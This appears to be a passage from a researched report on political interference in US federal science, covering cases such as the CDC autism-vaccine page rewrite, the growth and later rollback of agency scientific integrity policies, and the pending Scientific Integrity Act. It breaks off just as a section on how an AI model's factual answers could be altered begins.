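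Sebelius disputed the finding that the pill was safe for young girls, on the ground that the data were insufficient. If she had accepted the finding and argued that parents should be involved anyway, hers would have been a policy decision. Her point about the youngest girls was accurate, but few 11-year-olds would buy the pill, and FDA had not demanded comparable studies for other drugs sold on open shelves. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The administration dropped its appeal that June, and FDA approved the pill for all ages.

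The case is therefore closer to interference than its openness suggests. It is an example of officials publicly overruling a finding for a scientific reason too weak to support the result. The openness still limited the damage, because Sebelius left FDA's finding intact and Korman could use it against her. Under George W. Bush, FDA's own leaders had delayed an earlier version of the pill for years, and it took a GAO investigation to establish how unusual their handling had been.

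The second dispute was over who had helped write CDC's advice. In February 2021, weeks after Joe Biden took office, CDC published guidance on reopening schools. That May, the New York Post reported on emails that a conservative group had obtained through a records request. The emails showed that the American Federation of Teachers, a large union that had supported Biden, had seen a draft and suggested changes. CDC adopted at least two almost word for word. One was advice that schools offer alternative arrangements to staff who lived with someone at high risk from the virus. The other was a statement that CDC might need to update the guidance if a new variant caused high transmission.

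Republicans on the House subcommittee accused CDC of letting a political ally write its science. CDC replied that it routinely consults organizations that its guidance affects and had consulted dozens of them this time. But Henry Walke, a senior CDC official, testified that sharing a draft outside the agency was uncommon.

Neither passage altered a finding. Whether a teacher with a vulnerable spouse should be able to work from home is a policy question, and the sentence about variants was true. Unions, school boards and parents may all lobby an agency. On this evidence the episode does not meet the definition of political interference, though it would if CDC were shown to have changed its estimate of the risk in classrooms to please the union. CDC can still be faulted for not telling parents who read the guidance which sentences a union had proposed.

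### The vaccines and autism page

On November 19, 2025, CDC rewrote its web page on whether vaccines cause autism. A copy of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* from that August shows the earlier wording:

| Part of the page | August 2025 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| First key point | "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" | "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim" |
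| Second key point | "No links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" | "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities" |
| Heading | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | "Vaccines do not cause Autism*" |

The heading stayed because of a promise Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had made to win confirmation. He had needed the vote of Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician and chair of the Senate health committee, and had assured him that such statements would stay on CDC's website. CDC explained in a footnote, marked by the asterisk, that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the committee's chair.

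Kennedy told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change. Political appointees at HHS devised it and had an employee in the acting CDC director's office post it, sources at the agency told CBS News. Until then, CDC had changed the page only after consulting its specialists in developmental disabilities and immunization. A former CDC employee quoted by KFF Health News said nobody consulted the disability specialists this time.

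The American Academy of Pediatrics concludes that there is no link between vaccines and autism, based on 40 high-quality studies conducted in seven countries since 1998 and involving 5.6 million people, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

Kennedy's version does have a point, because researchers have studied some vaccines much more than others. They have studied the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine the most. A 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A careful editor could have added this difference in evidence to the old page.

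The rewrite went much further. It faulted the old statement because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link, but no study can rule out every effect, however small. By that standard, CDC could hardly tell the public that anything was safe. The new text also omits a 2013 CDC study, described on the old page, which found that children with and without autism had received the same total number of antigens, the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response, by age two. That finding is relevant to infant vaccines in general.

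Health authorities also did not ignore the studies that suggested a link. The new text itself describes how official reviewers examined two of them and judged the evidence too weak. The text also cites a large Danish study of aluminum, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. The study found no overall increase in developmental disorders, but the text highlights one raised figure for Asperger's syndrome from the supplementary tables. When researchers compare many subgroups, a few will usually differ by chance.

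HHS defended the rewrite as a correction. According to the new text, CDC had been violating the Data Quality Act by stating that vaccines do not cause autism. That law is also called the Information Quality Act, and the Interior Department's acting inspector general had examined the drilling report under it in 2010. The law requires accuracy, but it gives no reason to prefer the appointees' reading of the studies to that of the specialists they bypassed.

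Scientists and autism groups condemned the change. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who co-edits the journal *Vaccine*, predicted that people would cite the page as evidence "even though it's completely invented", KFF Health News reported. Cassidy publicly contradicted the page the next day. Other pages on the CDC and FDA websites still stated that studies showed no link, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). A parent or an AI model searching those sites could therefore find either answer.

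By the definition used here, the rewrite was political interference. Kennedy had long held a public position on the question, and he imposed it over the agency's finding without support from its experts or from any study strong enough to overturn their conclusion. He replaced the source page with one that added doubt, at the same web address that doctors and parents already trusted.

In July 2026 CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" and that HHS will update the page as reliable evidence appears. Cassidy called this an act of good faith and dropped his resistance to Trump's nominee for CDC director, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The new footnote is true, but scientists can rule out one cause without knowing the others. Replacing the old footnote also removed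 the only explanation of why the heading contradicts the text beneath it.

In August Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link. In September the main text of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* was still the November 2025 version, which described a study that reported three times the risk of autism among newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B, without mentioning that the study had been retracted.

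## What rules did US agencies adopt to protect their science?

Agencies wrote most of their scientific integrity rules in response to the disputes of the George W. Bush years. NASA acted early, issuing a media policy in March 2006, two months after James Hansen took his complaint to the New York Times. The policy let employees talk to reporters about their work and required them to label personal opinions as their own. By 2023, Congress, two presidents and the White House science office had extended the rules from press interviews to nearly everything the government does with science.

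### From press interviews to a model policy

*Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* (Gallo 2022), a primer for members of Congress, traces the government-wide rules to a section of the America COMPETES Act. Congress passed it in 2007, partly because some members believed the administration had politicized research. The section required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write principles for releasing federal scientists' results and preventing their "intentional or unintentional suppression or distortion". OSTP director John Marburger sent agencies his guidance in May 2008, mainly on talking to the media and sharing data.

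President Obama went further in a memorandum of March 2009. He set out six principles, under which agencies were to hire scientists for their credentials, use peer review, publish the findings behind their policies, protect whistleblowers and have procedures for cases where someone may have compromised the science. He asked OSTP's new director, John Holdren, to turn the principles into guidance, which took 21 months.

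Holdren's memorandum of December 2010 addressed several of the Bush-era disputes. It barred political officials from suppressing or altering findings, and agencies from revising the reports of their outside advisory committees. It allowed scientists to speak to reporters about their official work after coordinating with their supervisor and the press office, and required agencies to have a way to settle disputes over interviews.

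Holdren left the details to each agency, and GAO's *Scientific Integrity Policies* (2019) counted 24 departments and agencies that wrote policies. The policies varied widely. Some defined scientific integrity, some defined only a breach of it, and several did neither. The Interior Department's code of conduct applied to decision-makers at every level, whereas NOAA's policy did not apply to the Commerce Department officials who helped produce the Hurricane Dorian statement.

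President Biden issued his own memorandum a week after taking office in January 2021. It extended the rules to agencies that use science but don't conduct research. Every agency had to appoint a senior career employee as its scientific integrity official and publish a process for reporting, investigating and appealing complaints. Biden also ordered a review of the existing policies. A task force of 57 people from 29 agencies published its findings in the National Science and Technology Council's *Protecting the Integrity of Government Science* (2022).

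The National Science and Technology Council followed up in January 2023 with its framework, which gave the government its first common definition of scientific integrity: "adherence to professional practices, ethical behavior, and the principles of honesty and objectivity". The definition applies to anyone who conducts, manages, uses or communicates science, and it lists protection from inappropriate influence as one of the hallmarks of integrity. The council kept the definition broad to suit agencies with different missions, but such general wording makes violations hard to prove. The framework's model policy was more useful because agencies could copy its specific prohibitions and procedures. OSTP planned to check agencies' progress every two years.

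OSTP's *Scientific Integrity Policy* (2023), which covers the office's own staff, calls for integrity rules to evolve as the government develops and uses AI. In discussing AI, the 2022 task force worried mostly about unrepresentative training data and algorithms that nobody can inspect, and did not discuss officials changing a model's answers.

### The parts of a policy

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which conducts and funds medical research, adopted a detailed policy that followed the model closely. *The Scientific Integrity Policy of the National Institutes of Health* (2024) took effect on December 30, 2024, three weeks before the administration changed. It bound all NIH employees, including political appointees, as well as research fellows and advisory committee members. It only encouraged contractors and grant recipients to follow the same principles, although about 80 percent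 of NIH's research investment supports outside scientists, whose work falls under other rules.

**Prohibitions.** The policy banned political interference at every stage of research, from the design of a study to the use of its results. But NIH defined such interference rather narrowly, as seeking "inappropriate partisan advantage", which might not cover an appointee who buried a vaccine study out of sincere personal conviction. A separate ban on "inappropriate influence" covered most such cases because it applied regardless of motive. It prohibited attempts to shape science against accepted methods and without a scientific, legal, security or "programmatic management" justification. The term "programmatic management" is vague enough to leave an appointee some room to influence the science.

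NIH also prohibited less direct pressure. Managers could not intimidate scientists into changing their professional opinions, and the agency could end an outside researcher's grant early only as the law and its grant rules allowed.

**The right to speak.** NIH encouraged its scientists to give interviews about their work but did not require them to. They had to seek advice from the agency's career press staff, which the council's model policy only recommended. Specifying career staff made it harder for a political appointee, such as George Deutsch at NASA, to interfere. The Society of Professional Journalists had wanted scientists to be able to give interviews without a press officer present, according to its Washington chapter's *US Government Scientific Integrity Fast-Track Action Committee releases report*.

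NIH had to let a scientist review the scientific content of a news release or other document before its release if it relied heavily on her research, listed her as an author or presented her scientific opinion. The policy did not specify what would happen if she objected. The 2022 task force had recommended a stronger right of last review, which would keep anyone from changing the scientific content after she had approved it.

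NIH's associate director for science policy also served as its scientific integrity official. The official reported to the chief scientist, who was also the agency's principal deputy director, and so worked two levels below the director. NIH could remove the official only for reasons "consistent with applicable law", which adds little to the protection that any career employee has. A panel of career employees with expertise in areas such as ethics and whistleblower protection could help judge complaints.

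Under NIH's rules, scientists who disagreed were to discuss the matter among themselves, then consult a manager and, if necessary, ask the office that oversees NIH's in-house research for help. They could settle on one view, run more studies, find a theory that reconciled the two sides or record the disagreement. NIH defined a differing scientific opinion as one held by researchers who are "substantively engaged" in the subject. Under that definition, Philip Cooney, a lawyer, could not have defended his climate edits as one side of a scientific dispute.

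### A complaint from filing to finding

Suppose that the toxicologist who estimated 30 extra cancers works at NIH, and that a political appointee there changes the number to 3 in a news release. Under the 2024 policy, her complaint would go through these steps:

1. She asks the scientific integrity official for informal advice or files a formal complaint. A colleague who noticed the change could file instead, and either of them could do so anonymously.
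2. The official makes an initial assessment and decides whether to investigate. If another office already handles that kind of case, as the inspector general does with fraud, the complaint goes there.
3. A committee made up of the official and other integrity officials interviews witnesses, reads documents and consults experts.
4. The official decides whether there was a loss of scientific integrity and reports the finding to the responsible managers.
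5. The toxicologist and the appointee can each appeal.
6. If the finding stands, NIH corrects the news release. It also includes the case in an annual report, as far as possible without identifying anyone.

The complaint could fail at almost any point, and she might never file it. Many agencies told the National Science and Technology Council's task force that fear of retaliation kept staff from reporting, and the task force warned that whistleblower protections may not cover every type of violation. Filing anonymously would give her some protection, but investigators could not ask her follow-up questions. If only a few people had seen the original text, the appointee might still guess who had complained.

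The integrity official might also decline to investigate. NIH's policy allowed appeals against findings and corrections but did not mention appeals against a refusal to open a case. It also set no deadlines. Most people who read a news release do so within days, so a correction a year later would reach few of those who saw the wrong number.

An investigation could run short of evidence. The task force wanted integrity officials to have clear authority to compel cooperation. NIH promised its official the "independence necessary to gather and protect information" but did not expressly grant the power to make an appointee testify or hand over drafts. In the Dorian case, a Commerce Department lawyer had not kept the drafts.

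The integrity official could only report a finding to managers, who would decide what to do about the appointee, so even a clear finding would not automatically lead to a penalty. Correcting the text can also depend on the agency's leaders. The task force found that a guide called "Opening up America Again" appeared on CDC's website in April 2020, although CDC had not written, scientifically reviewed or approved it. CDC removed it in February 2021, after the administration changed and the agency's director asked for a review of all its COVID-19 guidance.

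### When the accused runs the agency

The procedure was weakest when the person who changed the number was the NIH director. The policy had the chief scientist step in if someone accused the integrity official, but it named nobody to handle a complaint against the director. The integrity official would have to investigate the director, their boss's boss, and then report to managers who also worked for the director. The toxicologist could turn to the department's inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower cases, but she could have done that without the policy. If the health secretary had ordered the change, NIH's policy would not apply to the secretary, and the toxicologist would have to rely on the department's policy.

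The task force concluded in 2022 that the professional standards and misconduct rules that restrain scientists are "not effective against high-level officials". It said that in the Dorian case, the people who could have imposed penalties had ordered the wrongdoing themselves. It suggested that an interagency body could help investigate and judge such cases and enforce remedies.

The National Science and Technology Council did create a subcommittee of agencies' integrity officials, but with a much weaker role. It could advise an agency that asked for an outside review, but an accused agency head could choose not to ask. It could also share analysis of public allegations against senior officials.

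There is a case for this restraint, because agency heads answer to an elected president, and a panel of career employees with the power to punish them would create its own accountability problem. But the council could have required the subcommittee to investigate every credible complaint against an agency head and publish its conclusions, leaving any punishment to the president and Congress.

### Evidence on whether the rules worked

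For its 2019 review, GAO examined nine agencies that do a large amount of research in their own facilities. All nine had policies that were generally consistent with the parts of Holdren's guidance that GAO checked. They had done less to put them into practice:

| Safeguard | Agencies with it, out of nine | Agencies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Educating staff about the policy | 7 | Office of Fossil Energy, National Institute of Standards and Technology |
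| An official to oversee it | 8 | Office of Fossil Energy |
| Monitoring and evaluating how it works | 4 | Office of Fossil Energy, National Institute of Standards and Technology, Federal Aviation Administration, NOAA, US Geological Survey |
| Written procedures for alleged violations | 7 | Office of Fossil Energy, NASA |

The Energy Department's Office of Fossil Energy lacked all four. NASA still had no written procedure for handling alleged violations 13 years after Hansen's complaint. GAO made 10 recommendations to six agencies, and all six agreed to act on them.

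The review shows whether agencies had set up procedures, but not whether those procedures prevented interference. GAO did not assess whether officials were trying to influence research. It also left out the part of Holdren's guidance on public communications, although most of the documented interference concerned what agencies told the public. GAO did not choose the nine agencies at random, so the results do not represent the government as a whole.

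Complaint records are hard to interpret too. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group for government workers, found that Interior Department staff had filed few complaints and that the department had upheld none since 2015, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Scientific Integrity Policies Now Dead Letters* (2019). The group concluded that scientists had almost no chance of correcting a breach. But the record would look the same if interference were rare or if staff had settled their concerns informally. In some years, for instance, EPA has received 60 to 90 requests for advice on scientific integrity, and some of those conversations may have prevented violations that would have led to complaints.

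Surveys can reach people who never complain. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a survey to more than 63,000 federal scientists at 16 agencies, and about 4,200 (roughly 7 percent) responded. Many respondents reported censorship of their work, especially on climate change, which is good evidence that the experience extended beyond a few famous cases.

We cannot use the survey to estimate what share of federal scientists experienced censorship. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and people who feared exposure less likely, so the results could overstate or understate the problem. A scientist who loses a paragraph may also not know whether a manager cut it for political reasons or because it was badly argued. Even if everyone had answered, a single survey could not show what the integrity policies had achieved. Researchers would need to ask the same questions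 before and after agencies adopted the policies, and preferably compare agencies with strong and weak ones, because a change of president could alter the answers on its own.

The 2022 task force judged federal science "fundamentally sound" and said that few violations were reported for so large an enterprise, but it warned that staff underreport them. It also thought that interference by people outside research was growing, based on a 2018 analysis by Emily Berman and Jacob Carter of cases going back to the 1950s. Berman and Carter found that cases had become more numerous and more varied in recent years. Part of that increase may come from better detection, since advocacy groups and agencies now keep records that nobody kept in the 1950s.

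The task force had a stake in its findings, since many of its members had written or run the policies under review. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things to Know About the Recent Scientific Integrity Report* criticized the agencies' reviews of themselves as insufficient. The task force had no mandate to examine new allegations, and it chose its recommended practices largely on expert opinion because it lacked the time to evaluate them fully. Still, its admission about high-level officials is more convincing because its members had good reason to judge their own work kindly.

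### Executive authority

Most of these rules rest on the president's authority over the executive branch. The 2007 law requires research agencies to have policies on releasing data and results, but it does not require an independent integrity official, an investigation of every credible complaint or a penalty for anyone who interferes. Those requirements came from presidential memoranda, White House guidance and the agencies themselves. As a result, OSTP's own policy expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A scientist whose agency ignored such a policy would generally have to rely on another law that the agency had broken, such as a whistleblower statute.

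A president can issue executive rules quickly, and an agency can adapt them to its work without waiting for Congress. Gallo notes, however, that some experts were concerned about how much the policies varied and wanted Congress to legislate clear standards and a means of enforcing them. A statute would also have been harder to undo than a memorandum, which a later president can cancel by signing another. Agencies can then withdraw the policies they based on the cancelled memorandum, as some began to do in 2025.

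## What happened to those rules from 2025 on?

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2021 memorandum on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Most agency policies based on it stayed in place at first, but NIH withdrew its own in March, less than three months after it took effect. NIH (2024) had presented the policy as a written version of its "long-standing expectations", so withdrawing it did not make interference acceptable. But the toxicologist in our example would have lost the investigating committee, the appeal and the annual report that the policy promised, and would have had to rely on the more general HHS policy.

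### Executive Order 14303

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It directed agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies in force on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, until they had written new ones. It also directed them to undo any posts and procedures they had created under Biden's memorandum.

Restoring the policies in force in January 2021 still left some protection, because many of them dated from Obama's presidency. EPA returned to its 2012 policy. The Interior Department returned to its 2014 policy, according to USGS's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*. Agencies had written these policies under John Holdren's memorandum, which barred political officials from suppressing or altering findings. The main losses were Biden's additions, such as a senior career integrity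 official at every agency and a published appeals process.

The new policies had to promote "gold standard science", which the order defines by nine qualities. Science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative across disciplines, and skeptical of its own findings and assumptions. It should also test hypotheses that evidence could prove wrong, go through unbiased peer review, treat negative results as useful, and be free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to any of these as general aims, but none addresses who may change a finding after scientists have reached it.

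OSTP (2025) explained the nine qualities in guidance that June. Agencies were to encourage researchers to share raw data and code, pay for studies that repeat earlier ones, and support "adversarial collaborations", in which scientists who disagree design a test together. They were also to discourage claims that go well beyond the data. Some of this suits a laboratory better than a regulator, because regulators often rely on studies that can't be repeated, such as those of a hurricane's effects or of workers exposed to a solvent. The guidance does let agencies adapt the rules to their missions.

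The order also set rules that took effect within 30 days. Agencies must publish the data and models behind findings that clearly affect important policies, with exceptions for matters such as privacy and national security. Employees must document uncertainty and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action, but the order does not define either phrase.

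### Who enforces the order

Each agency head must put a "senior appointee" in charge of judging alleged violations. A senior appointee is either someone the president appointed or a noncareer member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top rank of managers. The appointee can have scientific information corrected, and can refer employees for discipline if they have also broken an agency policy. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to.

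This is the only process for judging such complaints unless another law provides otherwise. Employees can still go to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel because statutes give those offices their powers.

As written, the order applies to appointees as well as scientists. It covers employees "regardless of job classification" and requires their public statements to match the underlying analysis. An appointee who changed the toxicologist's estimate from 30 cancers to 3 without new analysis would break that rule, but another appointee, chosen by the same agency head, would judge the case.

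The first appointee could instead leave the number alone and accuse the toxicologist of relying on an overly precautionary assumption about low exposures. The senior appointee could agree, order the estimate corrected to 3 and, if the toxicologist had also broken an agency policy, refer her for discipline. The public would get the same wrong number, and the agency would be on record as having enforced its scientific standards.

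### The administration's case

The administration argues that its predecessors had already politicized government science and that the order prevents them or anyone else from doing it again. It points out that public confidence in scientists had fallen and that leading researchers had falsified data. It also objects that the Biden administration encouraged agencies to bring diversity, equity and inclusion into every aspect of science. The order gives three examples of agencies using science misleadingly:

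- CDC's 2021 guidance on reopening schools included edits by a teachers' union, and the order blames the guidance for keeping many schools partly closed.
- The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of NOAA, based an opinion on a worst-case projection for North Atlantic right whales, although it considered that projection "very likely" wrong. Its proposals could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion.
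- Agencies estimated the effects of climate change with a scenario called RCP 8.5, which assumes that the world will burn more coal by 2100 than some estimates of what it can recover.

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, also argued in the journal *Science* that those appointed to represent the people should help direct taxpayer-funded research, according to *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025). He wanted to keep partisan politics out of science, but also to protect "democratic government from the excessive influence of the scientific establishment". Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* as a direct response to unreproducible research.

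The whale case is the administration's best example, because a court agreed that looking for the worst case had skewed how the agency read the evidence. An agency that publishes an estimate it thinks is wrong misleads the public even if it means well. Criticism of RCP 8.5 is also fair when agencies present the scenario as likely, though the order itself describes them as using it for a "higher" warming scenario. The schools example is weaker, because neither of the union's known additions changed a finding.

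These cases support the order's rules on assumptions and uncertainty, but they do much less to justify its enforcement system. The order does not show that in any of them a career integrity official had failed to stop an appointee or a scientist, or that a political appointee would have judged the evidence better. Kratsios did not directly answer critics of the enforcement process. His democratic argument supports letting elected leaders decide what to study and what to do about the results, but not letting them decide factual questions such as how many whales there are.

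### The critics' case

Taylor reports that David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, two professors who also wrote in *Science*, argued that political appointees could now "override conclusions and interpretations of government scientists". FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order contains nothing about preventing political interference before agencies release findings. The appointee's power to correct findings is as broad as FABBS fears, but FABBS somewhat overstates the power to punish, because the order only allows referrals to personnel officials.

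The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* that the term "independent science" appears in neither the order nor the guidance. The guidance calls for independent experts to review grant proposals and manuscripts, but not for anyone independent to investigate an appointee who alters the result afterward.

Critics also feared that officials would use the rules on uncertainty to manufacture doubt. Andrew Rosenberg, formerly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned in E&E News' *Trump’s science guidelines could amplify climate skeptics* that industry can use any added uncertainty as a reason to delay action. Philip Cooney's climate edits of 2002 and 2003 show how officials can add doubt by changing individual words. The order does require statements to match the analysis, which should rule out exaggerated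 doubt as well as exaggerated certainty, but whether it does so in practice depends on who enforces it.

One early dispute concerns formaldehyde, which EPA regulates. Gehrke and Pacenza report that EPA cited the peer review of its existing risk assessment as a reason to recalculate the risk, then maintained that the new draft calculation did not need peer review. If their account is right, EPA was selective about peer review, one of the nine qualities that the order requires.

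Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought it was logical to worry that the administration would misuse the order, but he also thought scientists had helped bring it about by being slow and defensive when others found errors in their work. The White House quoted his criticism of scientists in a press release. Days later, he called the administration hypocritical because a CDC report on vaccines had cited fake studies.

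### What agencies did next

Agencies had to publish plans for carrying out the order by August 22, 2025, and report to OSTP every year starting in September 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) is 41 pages long and covers each of the nine qualities, along with training, technology and ways to measure compliance, but has no section on political interference. In September 2025, the Interior Department revived a 2018 policy on open science. In *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (2025), the department accused the previous administration of weakening transparency and rigor.

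The order did not force agencies to drop their bans on interference. The Department of Justice still prohibited "inappropriate influence", with exceptions, in the policy it adopted that September. The Energy Department updated its rules in August 2026 to protect "alternative" and "dissenting" scientific opinions, according to AIP's *The Week of August 17, 2026* (2026). The updated rules could protect a scientist who resists an appointee, or one whose poorly supported view an appointee likes.

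The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, published a new policy on September 1, 2026. The new policy left out the agency's promise to "prohibit political interference or inappropriate influence on scientific activities", which was in the former policy, according to *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026). According to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026), NSF made the change to match a proposed White House rule on federal grants that Congress had temporarily blocked. The association called the removal an "egregious threat" to the public's interest in academic freedom.

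NSF appears to have kept more of its rules than that suggests. Its *Policies and Procedures* still defines inappropriate influence, including attempts to alter or suppress findings without a reasonable scientific justification, and says it can cause a loss of scientific integrity. A senior career employee is still the integrity official, and the inspector general handles complaints about NSF's leaders. But the procedures are undated, so NSF may not have updated them to match the new policy.

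### The Commerce Department's new text

The Commerce Department went further and, on August 19, 2026, replaced a scientific integrity policy that had taken effect on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump's inauguration. The policy covers NOAA, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product. It also covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops benchmarks for AI models.

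The department removed the old version from its website, but a copy survives in an internet archive. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* quotes several of its clauses, and Platypus Economics, a newsletter strongly critical of the change, gives a fuller account:

| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of scientific integrity | Honesty and objectivity, with "protection from inappropriate influence" as a hallmark | Honesty, objectivity and transparency |
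| Political interference | Banned at every stage, from funding research to using it | No mention |
| Findings | No suppressing, delaying or altering them for political purposes | No equivalent, but bureaus must correct false or mistaken information |
| Press officers and other officials | May not alter findings or direct scientists to do so | No equivalent |
| Dissent | Scientists can formally record a differing opinion | No equivalent |
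| Integrity official | Full-time career employee with scientific credentials | Any "senior Department Employee", or the deputy secretary or a designee if nobody is appointed |
| Reports on complaints | Published every year | Confidential, from bureaus to the integrity official, twice a year |

The new text improves on some older policies. It sets deadlines that NIH's policy lacked, with 14 days for a first review and 120 for an investigation. Three of the five members of an investigating committee must be experts in the subject. The text also expressly covers political appointees. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general.

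Investigators could not hold Commerce officials responsible under NOAA's policy for the Hurricane Dorian statement of 2019. In a similar case under the new order, a forecaster could file a complaint against the secretary's chief of staff, and the inspector general would receive it. But she could no longer cite a rule against altering findings for political purposes. She would have to show that the official had been dishonest or had departed from objectivity or professional practice. That would be hard to prove about a statement that was misleading but arguably accurate. Commerce also protects complainants' identities only until it reaches a final determination, which might discourage her from coming forward.

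A separate federal rule, known as the Trust Regulation, requires statistical agencies to be free from undue influence and lets the Commerce Department edit their releases only in a few narrow cases. Platypus Economics therefore goes too far in concluding that the department has made it legal to suppress economic statistics. The rule covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but not NOAA's forecasters.

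The August order may also have changed less in practice than the table suggests. Trump's executive order, read literally, had already suspended the January 2025 policy 15 months earlier, because Commerce had adopted it after January 2021. Commerce could still have kept the ban on interference in its permanent replacement, as the Justice Department did, but it left the ban out.

### The Census Bureau report

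The Census Bureau published a report on noncitizen voting on August 18, 2026, the day before Commerce changed its policy. According to Platypus Economics, the report claimed that 24,000 noncitizens had voted fraudulently in the 2020 election, but it named no authors and explained no methods. NPR reported that the team behind it had ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who directed the bureau under Biden, told NPR that the bureau's career experts had not taken part.

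Santos thought it "entirely possible" that Commerce had rewritten its policy to fit what it had just done. The dates are consistent with that, but also with a routine revision, because the executive order required new integrity policies. Commerce had been revoking and rewriting its internal orders since May, according to the Department of Commerce's *Updates* (2026), and it issued a separate order on gold standard science on the same day as the new integrity policy. Neither Commerce nor the bureau answered NPR's questions.

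No public document or testimony shows that the report caused the policy change, and the change cannot have permitted the report, because the report came first. If outsiders wrote the report and the bureau's statisticians had no chance to check it, publishing it under the bureau's name was a serious breach of normal practice, whatever the reason for the new policy.

### Why the rules were easy to undo

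Commerce made its change without a public announcement. Gretchen Goldman, Jules Barbati-Dajches and Joseph Reed, all of the Union of Concerned Scientists, write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such rules were so vulnerable because of problems of authority, blurred lines and durability.

An integrity official in a research office works close to the science and at some distance from political appointees, but has little power over the rest of the agency. A politically appointed chief scientist has more power, but the arrangement depends on that person's good faith. NIH's integrity official, who worked two levels below the director, lacked the power to save the policy. The executive order moved authority to the political level without any safeguard against an appointee acting in bad faith.

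The change was easier to defend because science and policy are hard to separate. An administration can give appointees power over assumptions, which are partly a matter of policy, and call this quality control instead of arguing for interference. In some cases, such as the whale projection, that description will have some merit.

The most basic problem was that most of the rules rested on executive authority alone, which made them easy to undo. Goldman, Barbati-Dajches and Reed write that a single order erased much of the progress made under Biden, although some agencies persisted. The Trust Regulation was harder to undo because it carries out a law Congress passed in 2018, and Commerce cannot repeal the regulation by rewriting an internal order.

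The three authors want agencies to accept complaints from the public and post them. They also want a larger role for outside bodies such as GAO and the National Academies. Their organization has campaigned for such rules for years. Public complaints could include groundless accusations, but posting complaints would at least have made it harder for an agency to ignore one about its own leaders.

### The Scientific Integrity Act

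The Scientific Integrity Act, a bill before Congress, would write many of the lost rules into law. Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, *H.R. 1106* (2025), in February 2025. Tonko acknowledged in the Congressional Record (2025) that administrations of both parties may have violated scientific integrity, but argued that the first Trump administration was the worst. Most of the bill's supporters are Democrats, though GovInfo's *Scientific Integrity Act* (2025) lists Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, among its original sponsors. The U.S. Senate's version, the *Scientific Integrity Act* (2026), followed in May 2026.

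The bill would amend the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which has a section on releasing federal research results. Every agency that funds, conducts or oversees research would have to prohibit suppressing or altering findings and keep political considerations out of scientific conclusions, according to The Lobby News' *Scientific Integrity Act*. Agencies would have 90 days to appoint a career integrity officer and 180 days to set up an appeals process, according to PolicyRisk's *Scientific Integrity Act*.

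Such a law would probably have limited what Trump could do in 2025. His order told agencies to return to their older integrity policies "except where required by law", so they would have had to keep a ban that Congress had imposed. But PolicySoup's *Scientific Integrity Act* notes that OSTP would approve and oversee the agencies' policies. A president who opposed the law could appoint an OSTP director who accepted weak policies.

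The House bill was still in committee in mid-2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Unless the outgoing Congress passes the bill in its last weeks, both versions will lapse when its term ends, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new majorities may be friendlier to the bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house.

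## Where can an AI model's factual answers be changed, and can outsiders tell?

Suppose Congress passed the Scientific Integrity Act and the toxicologist's estimate of 30 extra cancers reached the public intact. Her agency's AI model could still answer 3, or decline to answer, without anyone editing the report. Six parts of an AI service can produce that result:

| Point of change | Who controls it | Time and cost | How narrow a change can be | What outsiders may see |
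|---|---|---|---|---|
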